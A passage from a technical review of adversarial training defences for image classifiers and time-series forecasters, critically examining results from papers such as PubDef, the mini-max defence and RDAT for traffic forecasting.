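| Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding the third frozen network barely improved robustness to transferred attacks and reduced robustness to white-box attacks by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the classifier, and little from variety. Iterative white-box attacks, and single-step ones with a random start, worked about as well on the ensemble-trained networks as on the network trained only on attacks against itself.

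A larger ensemble-trained network, Inception ResNet v2, had a highest error of 27.0% under transferred attacks and came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 defence competition. A theorem also bounds the error under a new transferred attack if the attack is not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

Much stronger attacks soon followed. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the momentum attack, which fooled the version trained with three frozen networks more than 40% of the time when computed on six other networks at once. Hardened networks base their decisions on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network transfers badly to them. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) loosened the fit by averaging the gradient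 over slightly shifted copies of the image, which amounts to blurring the gradient. Computed on four ordinary networks, the best attack of this kind fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 78% to 85% of the time, compared with 13% to 28% for a plain single-step attack computed on the same four. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) needed only two ordinary networks to fool the same three ensemble-trained networks 82.5% to 90.0% of the time.

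The original evaluation did include iterative attacks, but in 2017 these transferred poorly. It therefore measured robustness to the transferred attacks of its day.

### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, gave up on white-box robustness from the start. Their attacker downloads public image classifiers, runs known attacks on them, and hopes that the results transfer. This attacker cannot train a model or send the target many queries. For each of three image collections, Sitawarin and colleagues gathered 24 public classifiers and 11 attack methods, 264 combinations in all. The defender minimises

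$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_i), y\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation from combination $i$ and $\pi_i$ its weight. The perturbations do not depend on $\theta$, so the developer can compute them before training starts. In practice, drawing one combination at random at each iteration worked about as well as anything more elaborate.

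PubDef trains on only three or four of the 264 combinations, all with PGD. The way the public classifiers were trained matters, so the defender picks an ordinary one and others hardened against perturbations with a cap on each pixel, against image corruptions and, where available, against perturbations with a cap on their Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out the corruption-hardened source or the Euclidean one lowered accuracy under attack by around 30%. Going from 4 sources to as many as 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

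| Images | Undefended, clean | PubDef, clean | PubDef, worst of 264 | Standard adversarial training, clean | Standard, worst of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

PubDef is better on both counts, which is rare for a defence. It also held up well against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was only 1.7 points lower than under the worst training attack, and on ImageNet it was 7.6 points lower.

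Training on stored perturbations also takes less time if it runs for more than 20 epochs. If one epoch of standard adversarial training takes time $T$, computing the stored perturbations takes $16T$ and each epoch after that takes $0.2T$, so 50 epochs take $26T$ in total instead of $50T$. Training another model on the same perturbations for 50 epochs takes only $10T$.

PubDef's robustness covers little else. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps cuts its accuracy to 0%. A query-based attack with 1,000 queries cut it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for standard adversarial training. Adding random noise, an existing defence against query-based attacks, closed that gap but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Sitawarin and colleagues also accept that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps get around the defence.

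No later paper appears to have attacked PubDef directly. PubDef's tests were harder than those of ensemble adversarial training because they already included attacks that average over shifted images.

Robustness to a surrogate's attacks can be a very poor guide to robustness in general. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), PGD attacks computed on an ordinary image network succeeded against a hardened network of the same architecture 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for PGD attacks computed on the hardened network itself.

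Adversarially trained models may make better surrogates than normally trained ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers and found that perturbations transferred more effectively when computed on the adversarially trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite, but their adversarially trained networks had masked gradients, which weaken any attack computed on them.

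### How training can cancel a fixed surrogate

In the two-reading example, moving the forecaster's weights $(w_1, w_2)$ from $(0.6, 0.3)$ to $(0.45, 0.45)$ defeats the surrogate's attack but leaves the worst case as bad as before. The training loss shows why training would make this move. Because the surrogate's weights have signs $(+, -)$, its attack is either $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ or $(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$. Suppose that each occurs half the time, regardless of the forecaster's own clean error $e$. The average squared error on perturbed windows is

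$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e \pm \epsilon(w_1 - w_2))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + \epsilon^2 (w_1 - w_2)^2 .$$

Training on the fixed surrogate therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two weights, and equal weights make the penalty zero. With attacks on the forecaster itself, the average loss would instead be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|e| + \epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|))^2\big],$$

where the size of the weights matters and their difference does not. Equal weights leave $|w_1| + |w_2|$ at 0.9, and to bring it down training would have to make the forecaster respond less to its inputs.

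*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), a paper on neural networks that decode radio signals, attributes successful transfer partly to the target's vulnerability and partly to the alignment between the target's gradients and the surrogate's. In the example, training removes the alignment without changing the vulnerability, and the fraction of the attack that survives the transfer falls from 1/3 to 0.

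How much accuracy equal weights cost depends on how similar neighbouring readings are, because the forecast moves by 0.15 times the difference between them. Let $D$ be the typical (root-mean-square) difference. If 0.6 and 0.3 were the best weights for clean data, the change adds $0.0225\,D^2$ to the clean squared error. Training weighs this cost against the penalty. If both readings have the same variance, the share of the surrogate's effect that training cancels is

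$$\frac{4\epsilon^2}{4\epsilon^2 + D^2}.$$

The share that training cancels is one half when $D = 2\epsilon$, the amount by which the attack changes the gap between the two readings. It rises to 80% when neighbouring readings typically differ by $\epsilon$, and to 94% when they differ by half of $\epsilon$, so this shortcut helps more when the series is smoother.

Training favors the shortcut even more if the surrogate's attack uses the true future. The attack then pushes the surrogate's forecast away from the truth, so the perturbation's direction shows which side of the truth that forecast is on. When the two models tend to err on the same side, a forecaster with $w_1$ slightly below $w_2$ turns the perturbation into a correction. Its error on the perturbed training windows could then drop below its clean error, which would look like excellent robustness.

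Templates allow the same kind of cancellation, but with worse side effects. Tang and colleagues' network reads the logarithm of each load, so doubling the two latest loads adds 0.69 to both inputs. In a linear model this penalises $w_1 + w_2$, and training can remove the penalty with weights of opposite sign. Such a forecaster largely ignores the recent level of the load, which may explain part of the rise in clean error. It would also remain exposed to an attacker who raises one reading and lowers the next.

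More surrogates make cancellation harder. In the example, a second surrogate with signs $(+, +)$ would penalise the sum of the weights as well as their difference, and training could then reduce both penalties only by shrinking the weights. With 96 readings, though, four linear surrogates penalise only four combinations of the weights and leave 92 directions free. Neural surrogates penalise more directions because their perturbations vary from window to window. PubDef's results are consistent with this. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks on images lie in relatively few directions, which would explain why three or four sources protected against so many. The fall to 0% under white-box PGD means that some damaging directions were still unprotected.

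### Recomputing the attack at every step

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) applied standard adversarial training to two kinds of model that predict wind power for the next eight hours. The first is an LSTM that forecasts a single wind farm's output from its output over the past 12 hours and the predicted wind speeds for the next eight. They trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The second is a convolutional network that forecasts Germany's total wind power from maps of predicted wind speed.

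The attacker could change each predicted wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. On the power curve of a common turbine, a real change of that size should never alter the output by more than 10% of capacity. In every training iteration, Heinrich and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps on each window against the current weights, then updated the forecaster on the perturbed windows alone. Each iteration therefore needs about a hundred times as much computation as one in ordinary training.

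The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Forecaster | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, convolutional | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany, convolutional | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single farm, LSTM | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single farm, LSTM | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

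Adversarial training cut the error that the attack added to the German forecaster from 41 points to less than 2. A real change in wind of the same size would justify far less than a 41-point increase, so the ordinary network was reacting to patterns with no physical meaning. The farm forecaster was already fairly robust and hardly improved.

The clean error matters because most forecasts are presumably made on untampered data. Averaging the RMSE figures gives a rough break-even point. Hardening lowers the German network's average error if more than about 2.5% of its inputs are under attack, but it lowers the farm model's only if more than half are.

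Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the size of the input. For each hour, the German network takes as input five maps of 100 by 85 cells, or 42,500 wind speeds, while an attacker of a farm model can alter only eight wind speeds. Many small changes can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for linear models. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on either forecaster.

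The training attacks only tried to increase the error, but the German network also became better at resisting attacks that steered the forecast towards a chosen pattern. Heinrich and colleagues scored this resistance from 0 to 1, based on how much the error grew and how close the forecast came to the attacker's target. The average scores for four target patterns rose from at most 0.01 to at least 0.69, though the attack still succeeded on some windows. All the gradient attacks used for testing had the same PGD method and budget as the training attacks. Doubling the number of steps did not make the attack more successful, which is some evidence that it was near full strength.

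Recomputing the attack at every step does not guarantee robustness. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the classifier that masked its gradients had also been trained on attacks against its current weights, but these were single-step attacks. Recomputing helps only if the attack is strong enough to find damaging perturbations when they exist, and most of the computation goes into making it that strong.

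### An attacker limited by a detector

One way to reduce computation is to train on clean data first and use adversarial training only for fine-tuning. Anand and Pappas (2026) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* with Spacetime, a forecaster that carries a hidden state forward in time and updates it mostly through linear operations. Their main experiment predicts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. In each round of fine-tuning, they picked 1,000 windows, about 3% of the training data, attacked the current forecaster on them, and updated it with the true future values as targets.

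They also changed what limits the attacker. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker has to avoid setting off an alarm. The attack takes gradient steps that raise the forecast error and stops just before the alarm would sound, so the size of the perturbation depends on the detector. Anand and Pappas tried two detectors:

- An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the input window to two numbers and rebuilds it. It raises the alarm when the rebuilt window differs too much from the original. They set it to give four or five false alarms a month.
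- A check on the difference between the data and the forecaster's predictions, set to give two or three false alarms a year.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a third forecaster on attacks with an ordinary cap on their size.

Anand and Pappas show that if a linear forecaster outputs $Hx$ and the perturbation has Euclidean length at most 1, the largest possible shift in the forecast is exactly the largest singular value of the matrix $H$. In the two-reading example this is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.67$, and moving the weights to $(0.45, 0.45)$ lowers it only to 0.64, so cancelling the surrogate brings almost no real robustness under this kind of budget either. Anand and Pappas also show that if the matrices that update the hidden state are unstable, the bound on the error can grow exponentially with the look-back window or the horizon.

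Their main result is that fine-tuning against the autoencoder-limited attacker makes a forecaster about 10% more robust than fine-tuning with the ordinary cap does. The first four columns of numbers below come from their results, and the last is calculated from them.

| Limit on the attacker | Clean MAE | Attack size | MAE under attack | MAE per unit of attack | Rise in MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
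| Autoencoder | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Cap on size | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Prediction check | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The 10% gain is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39 in error per unit of attack size, or about 9% before rounding. The raw error under attack is 46% higher with the autoencoder, because that detector let through an attack 60% larger.

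Dividing the error by the attack size is a fair way to compare attacks of different sizes only if all of the error comes from the attack. Here about 46 units were present without any attack, and dividing these by a larger attack size makes the forecaster look more robust than it is. Subtracting the clean error first, as in the last column, reverses the ranking of the three forecasters. The differences are then small, and the attack results come from only 50 windows, so the figures give little reason to prefer any of the three. They also don't show how much fine-tuning helped, because Anand and Pappas don't report the original forecaster's error under attack on this dataset.

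They do make that comparison on three other datasets, using the autoencoder and equal attack sizes before and after fine-tuning. The error under attack fell by 5% on road traffic, 16% on river flow and 3% on daily births in the United States. On river flow and births, however, the clean error fell as well. On river flow it dropped from 10.62 to 7.35, while the error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. On births the attack added about 1 to a clean error of over 360, both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly reduced the damage done by the attack only on traffic, by about 8%, and the clean error there rose slightly.

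Anand and Pappas attribute the better clean forecasts to reduced overfitting. Extra training alone might have had the same effect, and fine-tuning a copy of the forecaster on clean windows for just as long would show whether it did.

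## Training a perturbation generator together with the forecaster

The forecaster can learn to cancel a fixed surrogate's attacks, and running PGD against the current forecaster multiplies the computation needed for every training step. A generator trained alongside the forecaster might avoid both problems, because it adapts as the forecaster changes and needs only one forward pass per perturbation. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) built such a defence for models that forecast several series at once in *Towards Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. Liu and colleagues presented the full version, which they call the *mini-max defence*, at ICLR in 2023.

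### Attacking one series through the others

Their main forecaster, DeepVAR, is a recurrent network that reads the recent history of several series and outputs a joint probability distribution over the future values of all of them. The forecast for one series therefore depends on the histories of the others, so an attacker can distort it without altering that series. Liu and colleagues call this an *indirect attack*. In their example, an attacker distorts a financial firm's forecast of one share price by trading in a few other shares.

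The attacker picks a false value $t$ for the forecast of the target series $I$, then looks for the perturbation that brings the expected forecast closest to it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\| \mathbb{E}[\hat y_I \mid x+\delta] - t \big\|^2 \quad \text{with } |\delta_{i,s}| \le \epsilon, \;\; \delta_I = 0, \;\; \text{and at most } \kappa \text{ series altered.}$$

Here $\delta_{i,s}$ is the change to series $i$ at time step $s$. The attacker may change at most $\kappa$ series, including every reading in each of them.

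Suppose the forecast for the target is $0.6a + 0.3b$, where $a$ is its own latest reading and $b$ is that of another series. An indirect attack can change only $b$, so it moves the forecast by at most $0.3\,\epsilon$. A forecaster that gave $b$ no weight would be immune to it. A defence can therefore do very well against indirect attacks by making the forecaster treat each series separately, but the forecaster then can't use any information the other series carry.

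Finding the best series to alter is a combinatorial problem. An attacker choosing five non-target series has only 126 options in a dataset of ten series, but over 50 billion in a standard electricity dataset with 370 customers. Liu and colleagues' *deterministic attack* avoids this search. It runs PGD on all the series, ranks the non-target series by the total size of their perturbations, keeps the perturbations of the top $\kappa$ and sets the rest to zero. PGD here needs the gradient of an average over randomly sampled forecasts. Liu and colleagues obtain it with a technique from *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020), which treats each sample as a smooth function of the input and some fixed random noise.

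The shortcut has two drawbacks. PGD optimizes the perturbations to all series together, so the ones that are kept may not be the best on their own. The cut from all series to $\kappa$ also isn't differentiable, so a developer can't train an attacker through it by gradient descent.

### The sparse layer

The *sparse layer* solves the second problem by making the choice of series random. For each series $i$ it draws a perturbation from a Gaussian distribution, whose learned parameters $\beta$ take the current window into account. It also draws a switch, which is on with probability $r_i$. If the switch is off, the series stays unaltered. The probabilities come from learned positive weights $\gamma_i$, one for each of the $d$ series:

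$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{series altered}] = \sum_i r_i \le \kappa .$$

The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and becomes an equality when all the weights are the same.

Altering each series $i$ with probability $r_i$ makes the attacker differentiable because the average loss changes smoothly with $r_i$. If altering the series gives loss $L_{\text{on}}$ and leaving it alone gives $L_{\text{off}}$, the average is $r_i L_{\text{on}} + (1-r_i) L_{\text{off}}$, with slope $L_{\text{on}} - L_{\text{off}}$. Gradient ascent therefore raises $r_i$ most for the series whose alteration increases the loss most. In any single draw, the choice to alter a series is either on or off and has no useful slope, so the trainer has to average over draws or replace the choice with a smooth approximation.

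The limit on the number of altered series holds only on average. With ten series, $\kappa = 5$ and equal weights, the layer alters six or more series in 38% of draws. The formula also lowers the expected number altered when the attacker concentrates its weight on fewer series. If all the weight is spread equally over $m$ of the $d$ series, that number is at most $\kappa\sqrt{m/d}$. With $\kappa = 1$, an attacker that puts all its weight on the most damaging of ten series can alter it only 32% of the time. With $\kappa = 5$, the formula gives a probability above 1 for a series with more than 40% of the total weight, so the probabilities need a cap.

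Liu and colleagues also use the sparse layer on its own as a *probabilistic attack*. For this attack, they refit $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each window, set the perturbation of the target series to zero and draw one perturbation from the resulting distribution.

### Two losses and an alternating algorithm

In the defence, the sparse layer has one set of parameters $\phi = (\beta, \gamma)$ for the whole training set. Writing $q_\phi$ for the distribution of its perturbations and $p_\theta$ for the forecaster's predicted distribution, the two sides have these objectives:

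$$\text{attacker: } \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q_\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)} \|\hat y - y\|^2, \qquad \text{forecaster: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q_\phi} \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta).$$

The attacker wants forecasts sampled from the model to be far from the true future $y$, while the forecaster wants to assign the true future a high probability. Each round of training has two steps:

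1. Hold the forecaster fixed and update the sparse layer to increase the squared error.
2. Hold the sparse layer fixed and update the forecaster to increase the log-likelihood of the true future values on the perturbed windows.

The pseudocode doesn't specify how many gradient steps the attacker and the forecaster each take, although these alternating updates can cycle instead of converging if the balance is wrong. It also omits the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The attacker must have one, since otherwise it could keep increasing the forecaster's error by making larger changes, so presumably the cap from the attack applies in training too.

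The two sides do not optimise the same quantity. For a single forecast value with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker's squared error is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$. If the distribution is Gaussian, the forecaster's loss is, up to a constant, $\log \sigma + (\mu - y)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Suppose an attack has moved the mean 3 units away from the truth:

| Forecast under attack | Attacker's squared error | Forecaster's loss |
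|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 3, $\sigma = 1$ | 10 | 4.5 |
| Mean off by 3, $\sigma = 3$ | 18 | 1.6 |
| Mean off by 1, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 1.04 | 10.9 |

Widening the forecaster's distribution from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 3$ lowers its loss and raises the attacker's score. The forecaster's loss is highest when a confident forecast is slightly wrong, but the attacker's score barely rewards finding such cases. A low training loss therefore does not bound the worst case in either squared error or likelihood.

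Anand and Pappas avoid this by using the same squared error for both sides. In their formulation, the forecaster fixes its weights first, and the attacker then responds as strongly as it can. Liu and colleagues write a single combined objective, the log-likelihood minus the squared error, which the forecaster maximises and the attacker minimises. The game would be zero-sum if each side optimised the whole objective, but in their algorithm each side updates only its own term.

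### How this differs from a generative adversarial network

Liu and colleagues compare their method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic fake data while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the fakes from real data. Both methods alternate updates between two opposing networks. GAN developers usually keep the generator after training and discard the discriminator, whereas here the developer keeps the forecaster and discards the generator. A GAN's generator is also trained to match the distribution of the real data. The sparse layer has no target distribution, and only $\kappa$ and the budget keep its perturbations realistic.

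Forecasting papers also use "adversarial training" to mean training a GAN. In *ForecastGAN* (2025), for example, the generator is the forecasting model and learns from the discriminator's gradients. The paper presents this as a way to make forecasts more robust to adversarial perturbations, but the GAN objective it describes does not include a search for changes to the input window that would make the forecast worse.

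### What the training attacker does not know

The defender cannot know how many series a real attacker will alter or which forecast they want to spoil. Liu and colleagues therefore set $\kappa = 5$ in all their training and allow the sparse layer to alter any series, including the one the test attack later targets.

This makes the training attacker more general than the test attacker, but in some ways weaker. The training attacker increases the error over all series and all future steps, while the test attacker targets one or two series at one or two steps. If a series' forecast depends mostly on its own history, much of the training attacker's perturbation will probably be direct changes to that history, which an indirect attacker cannot make. The training attacker also uses one set of parameters for every window, whereas the probabilistic test attack uses new ones for each. Like any generator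 whose input lacks the true future, it cannot reliably choose the direction that will increase the error.

### Results on ten series

Liu and colleagues trained DeepVAR on ten series at a time from four datasets. On the two main datasets, Traffic (hourly occupancy of San Francisco car lanes) and Electricity (hourly consumption of individual customers), the model predicted 24 hours from the previous 96. The attacker targeted the last hour of one customer's consumption, or the last two hours of two car lanes. The budget was very large, as each altered reading could change by half the largest value in the window. The false target was either half or double the model's own forecast, and the researchers reported whichever did more harm.

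They compared the mini-max defence with two simpler ones. *Data augmentation* multiplies each training input by random noise with a standard deviation of 10%. *Randomised smoothing* averages the forecasts of a model trained with data augmentation over many noisy copies of the window, and has a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) had already adapted randomised smoothing to single series. The table gives the weighted quantile loss, where lower is better.

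| Data and attack | $\kappa$ | Undefended | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | – | 0.2283 | 0.1573 | 0.1529 | 0.1837 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 3 | 0.2150 | 0.1884 | 0.1890 | 0.1687 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 9 | 0.4635 | 0.4058 | 0.4240 | 0.1970 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 9 | 0.4075 | 0.3544 | 0.3376 | 0.1911 |
| Electricity, no attack | – | 0.2853 | 0.2288 | 0.2176 | 0.2154 |
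| Electricity, deterministic | 9 | 0.8282 | 0.8412 | 0.8327 | 0.7503 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 1 | 0.4364 | 0.5923 | 0.5940 | 0.4935 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 3 | 0.7245 | 0.5738 | 0.4581 | 0.8079 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 5 | 0.9143 | 0.8422 | 0.9276 | 0.5265 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 9 | 1.0317 | 0.8139 | 0.8919 | 0.6466 |

The best result is on Traffic, where the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 9$ (here, all eight non-target series) doubled the undefended model's loss but raised the mini-max model's by only 7%. Simple noise gave better forecasts on clean data but hardly helped against this attack. The mini-max model was less robust in another Traffic experiment, where the attacker targeted the first hour of a single lane. Its loss rose by 56%, compared with 137% for the undefended model.

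Such a small rise under such a large budget suggests that the Traffic model may have learned to ignore the other lanes. Ignoring them would do little harm to its accuracy on clean data, since its clean loss was below that of the undefended model. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the mini-max defence with ten separate single-series forecasters, which are immune to indirect attacks by construction. That comparison would show whether the defence offers anything more than this immunity.

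On Electricity the benefit is much less clear. Against the probabilistic attack, the mini-max model did worse than the undefended one when $\kappa$ was 1 or 3, and much better when $\kappa$ was 5 or more. Against the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 9$, its advantage was only 9%, and Liu and colleagues give a spread of about ±0.4 for both losses in that comparison. They measured the mini-max model's clean loss on Electricity twice and got 0.2154 and 0.2342, so differences under 10% mean little. Smoothing with 30% noise instead of 10% did slightly better than the mini-max defence under this deterministic attack, with a loss of 0.7335, although its clean loss was 42% higher.

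Under the deterministic attack on Electricity, the defence lowered the quantile loss but raised the average relative error of the mean forecast by 17% to 28% for every $\kappa$ from 3 to 9. One possible reason is that the forecaster learned to widen its distribution, as its training loss encourages, which can improve the quantiles while making the mean worse. Another is that the relative error gives more weight to hours with low consumption. The relative error did not rise under the probabilistic attack, where the defence improved both measures with $\kappa$ at 5 or 7.

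The other two datasets add less than their tables suggest:

- **Taxi** (New York taxi rides). The mini-max model had the lowest loss in every test, but its clean loss was 1.04, compared with 1.21 for the undefended model. A forecaster that predicted zero for every quantile would score exactly 1, so neither model was any use even without an attack. Under the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 9$, both losses roughly doubled.
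- **Wiki** (daily views of Wikipedia pages). The mini-max model halved the loss that smoothing had under the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 9$, from 0.445 to 0.219. On clean data its loss was 0.233, about three times that of smoothing. At those figures, it gives better forecasts than smoothing on average only if over 40% of windows are under attack.

### Whether the attacks targeted the defended models

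A defence needs testing with attacks computed on the defended model. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed their attacks for each defence or computed them once on the undefended DeepVAR and reused them. If they reused them, the results measure robustness to attacks transferred from a very similar model, and a white-box attacker might cause a much higher loss than 0.1970 on Traffic. The difference can be very large, as it was for the hardened image network in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*.

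The results don't show which model the attacks were designed for. On Traffic, the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 3$ slightly reduced the mini-max model's loss, which would be unsurprising if the attack was designed for another model. But on Electricity, the probabilistic attack with $\kappa = 1$ harmed all three defended models more than the undefended one. That would be odd if the attack was designed for the undefended model, though random variation could explain it.

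Even if Liu and colleagues did recompute the attacks, some of them were far from the worst case. On Electricity, the mini-max model's loss under the probabilistic attack fell from 0.81 to 0.53 when $\kappa$ rose from 3 to 5. An attacker who may alter five series can choose to alter only three, so the worst-case loss cannot fall as $\kappa$ rises. On Taxi, the loss likewise fell from 1.69 to 1.49 as $\kappa$ rose from 5 to 9. The attacks may have fallen short partly because they were designed to produce a false forecast and did not directly maximise the quantile loss. The low losses at high $\kappa$ are therefore weak evidence of robustness. A stronger test would run PGD on each finished model from several random starts, directly maximising the model's error.

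### A point forecaster

Liu and colleagues repeated the Traffic experiment with Informer, a transformer-based network that predicts single values instead of distributions. The table gives the MSE under the deterministic attack.

| Horizon | $\kappa$ | Undefended | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | No attack | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| 24 hours | 5 | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.255 | 0.457 |
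| 24 hours | 9 | 1.314 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 2.182 |
| 168 hours | No attack | 0.359 | 0.377 | 0.343 | 0.394 |
| 168 hours | 5 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 0.552 | 0.636 |
| 168 hours | 9 | 1.214 | 1.294 | 1.234 | 1.178 |

At the 24-hour horizon, the mini-max defence made the forecaster less robust. Its error was the highest of the four models at every $\kappa$, and at $\kappa = 9$ it was 66% higher than with no defence. Both noise-based defences helped. At the longer horizon, all four models performed about equally, and the mini-max model had the lowest error only at $\kappa = 9$, by 3%.

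The mismatch between the two losses probably does not explain this failure. A point forecaster has no spread to widen, and with a Gaussian of fixed width, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the squared error. If Liu and colleagues trained Informer this way, the attacker and the forecaster were optimising the same quantity in opposite directions, and the defence still failed. A weak training attacker or unstable alternating updates could be responsible. The experiment does show that the success on Traffic depended on the forecaster and not just on the data.

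### Later work

No independent replication of the mini-max defence seems to have appeared by late 2026. Recent perturbation generators for time series, such as those of Xiao and colleagues and Baronov and colleagues, target fixed models. The closest successor, *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026), trains a generator together with an anomaly detector, a model that flags unusual stretches of a series. The generator replaces some of the detector's input.

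Their detector compresses and rebuilds a window of sensor readings, and its anomaly score is the rebuilding error. The generator outputs a mask $M_t$ between 0 and 1 for each time step, and the perturbed window is

$$\tilde x_t = M_t\, x_t + (1 - M_t)\, b,$$

where $b$ is each sensor's average over the window. The generator learns to raise the anomaly score on normal data and the detector learns to keep it low, so unlike in the mini-max defence, both sides compete over the same score. Hojjati and Armanfard train the detector alone for a few epochs first, to make the joint training more stable.

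The generator's loss includes a penalty $\lambda \sum_t M_t$, intended to make it alter as few time steps as possible. But in the formula for $\tilde x_t$, a mask value of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, so this penalty rewards the generator for replacing more of the window. Either the formula in the paper has the mask reversed or the perturbations are much less sparse than the paper claims.

Hojjati and Armanfard compared a generator that keeps learning with one that stays fixed, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Averaged over ten datasets, the detector's accuracy score (from 0 to 1) was 0.40 with a learning generator, 0.29 with a fixed one and 0.23 with none. A version that detects anomalies from forecast errors, and so contains a forecaster, scored 0.37 with a learning generator. These scores measure accuracy on unperturbed data. In robustness tests, the detector degraded more slowly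 than three rivals, but the tests used only random noise, so it remains unknown whether joint training protected it against a deliberate attack.

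## Learning which sensors to attack while training a traffic forecaster

In the mini-max defence, random switches determine which series the training attacker alters. Training a traffic forecaster involves the same choice on a larger scale, because a road network has hundreds of sensors and an attacker can probably reach only some of them. In 2023 Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the mini-max defence, proposed *reinforced dynamic adversarial training* (RDAT). Its surrogate attacker is a separate neural network, the policy network, which learns to pick the sensors. Ordinary PGD on the forecaster then computes the changes to their readings.

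### Why gradients do not settle the choice

An attacker who can alter 32 of the 325 speed sensors in PEMS-BAY, the San Francisco Bay Area dataset, has about $10^{44}$ possible sets to choose from. PGD can find damaging values only after the set is fixed.

Gradients offer a shortcut for choosing sensors. In their 2022 attack study, Liu and colleagues ranked sensors by *saliency*. They averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to each sensor's readings over a batch of windows, set negative entries to zero, and altered the sensors with the largest remaining gradients. Zeroing the negative entries discards every reading whose reduction would raise the error, even though the attack can reduce readings.

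A ranking also scores each sensor separately, by the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss the effect of large changes to several sensors at once. For example, a forecaster might predict the speed on each of three roads as the median of that road's three sensors, which read 60, 61 and 62 mph. Only the middle reading has a nonzero gradient. An attacker who can lower three readings by 30 mph each and follows the ranking would lower the middle one on each road, shifting each forecast by 1 mph. Lowering the two slowest readings on a single road would shift that road's forecast by 30 mph.

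It is less clear how much the choice of sensors matters in real networks. In the 2022 study, attacking random sensors raised the MAE on PEMS-BAY from 1.98 to 5.90, and attacking the most salient sensors raised it only slightly more, to 6.13. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) altered five sensors at a time and found that choosing them at random did more damage than choosing them by saliency in three of four tests. However, Zhang measured the error only at the selected sensors, so those tests don't capture damage that spreads to the rest of the network.

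### A policy network that picks sensors one at a time

The policy network reads the same window $x$ as the forecaster and outputs a set $\Omega$ of $\eta$ sensors. Its first part, the encoder, resembles Graph WaveNet, the forecaster that Liu and colleagues mainly defend. Some of the encoder's layers mix each sensor's data with that of related sensors, and others combine data across time steps. The encoder outputs a list of numbers describing the current state of each sensor.

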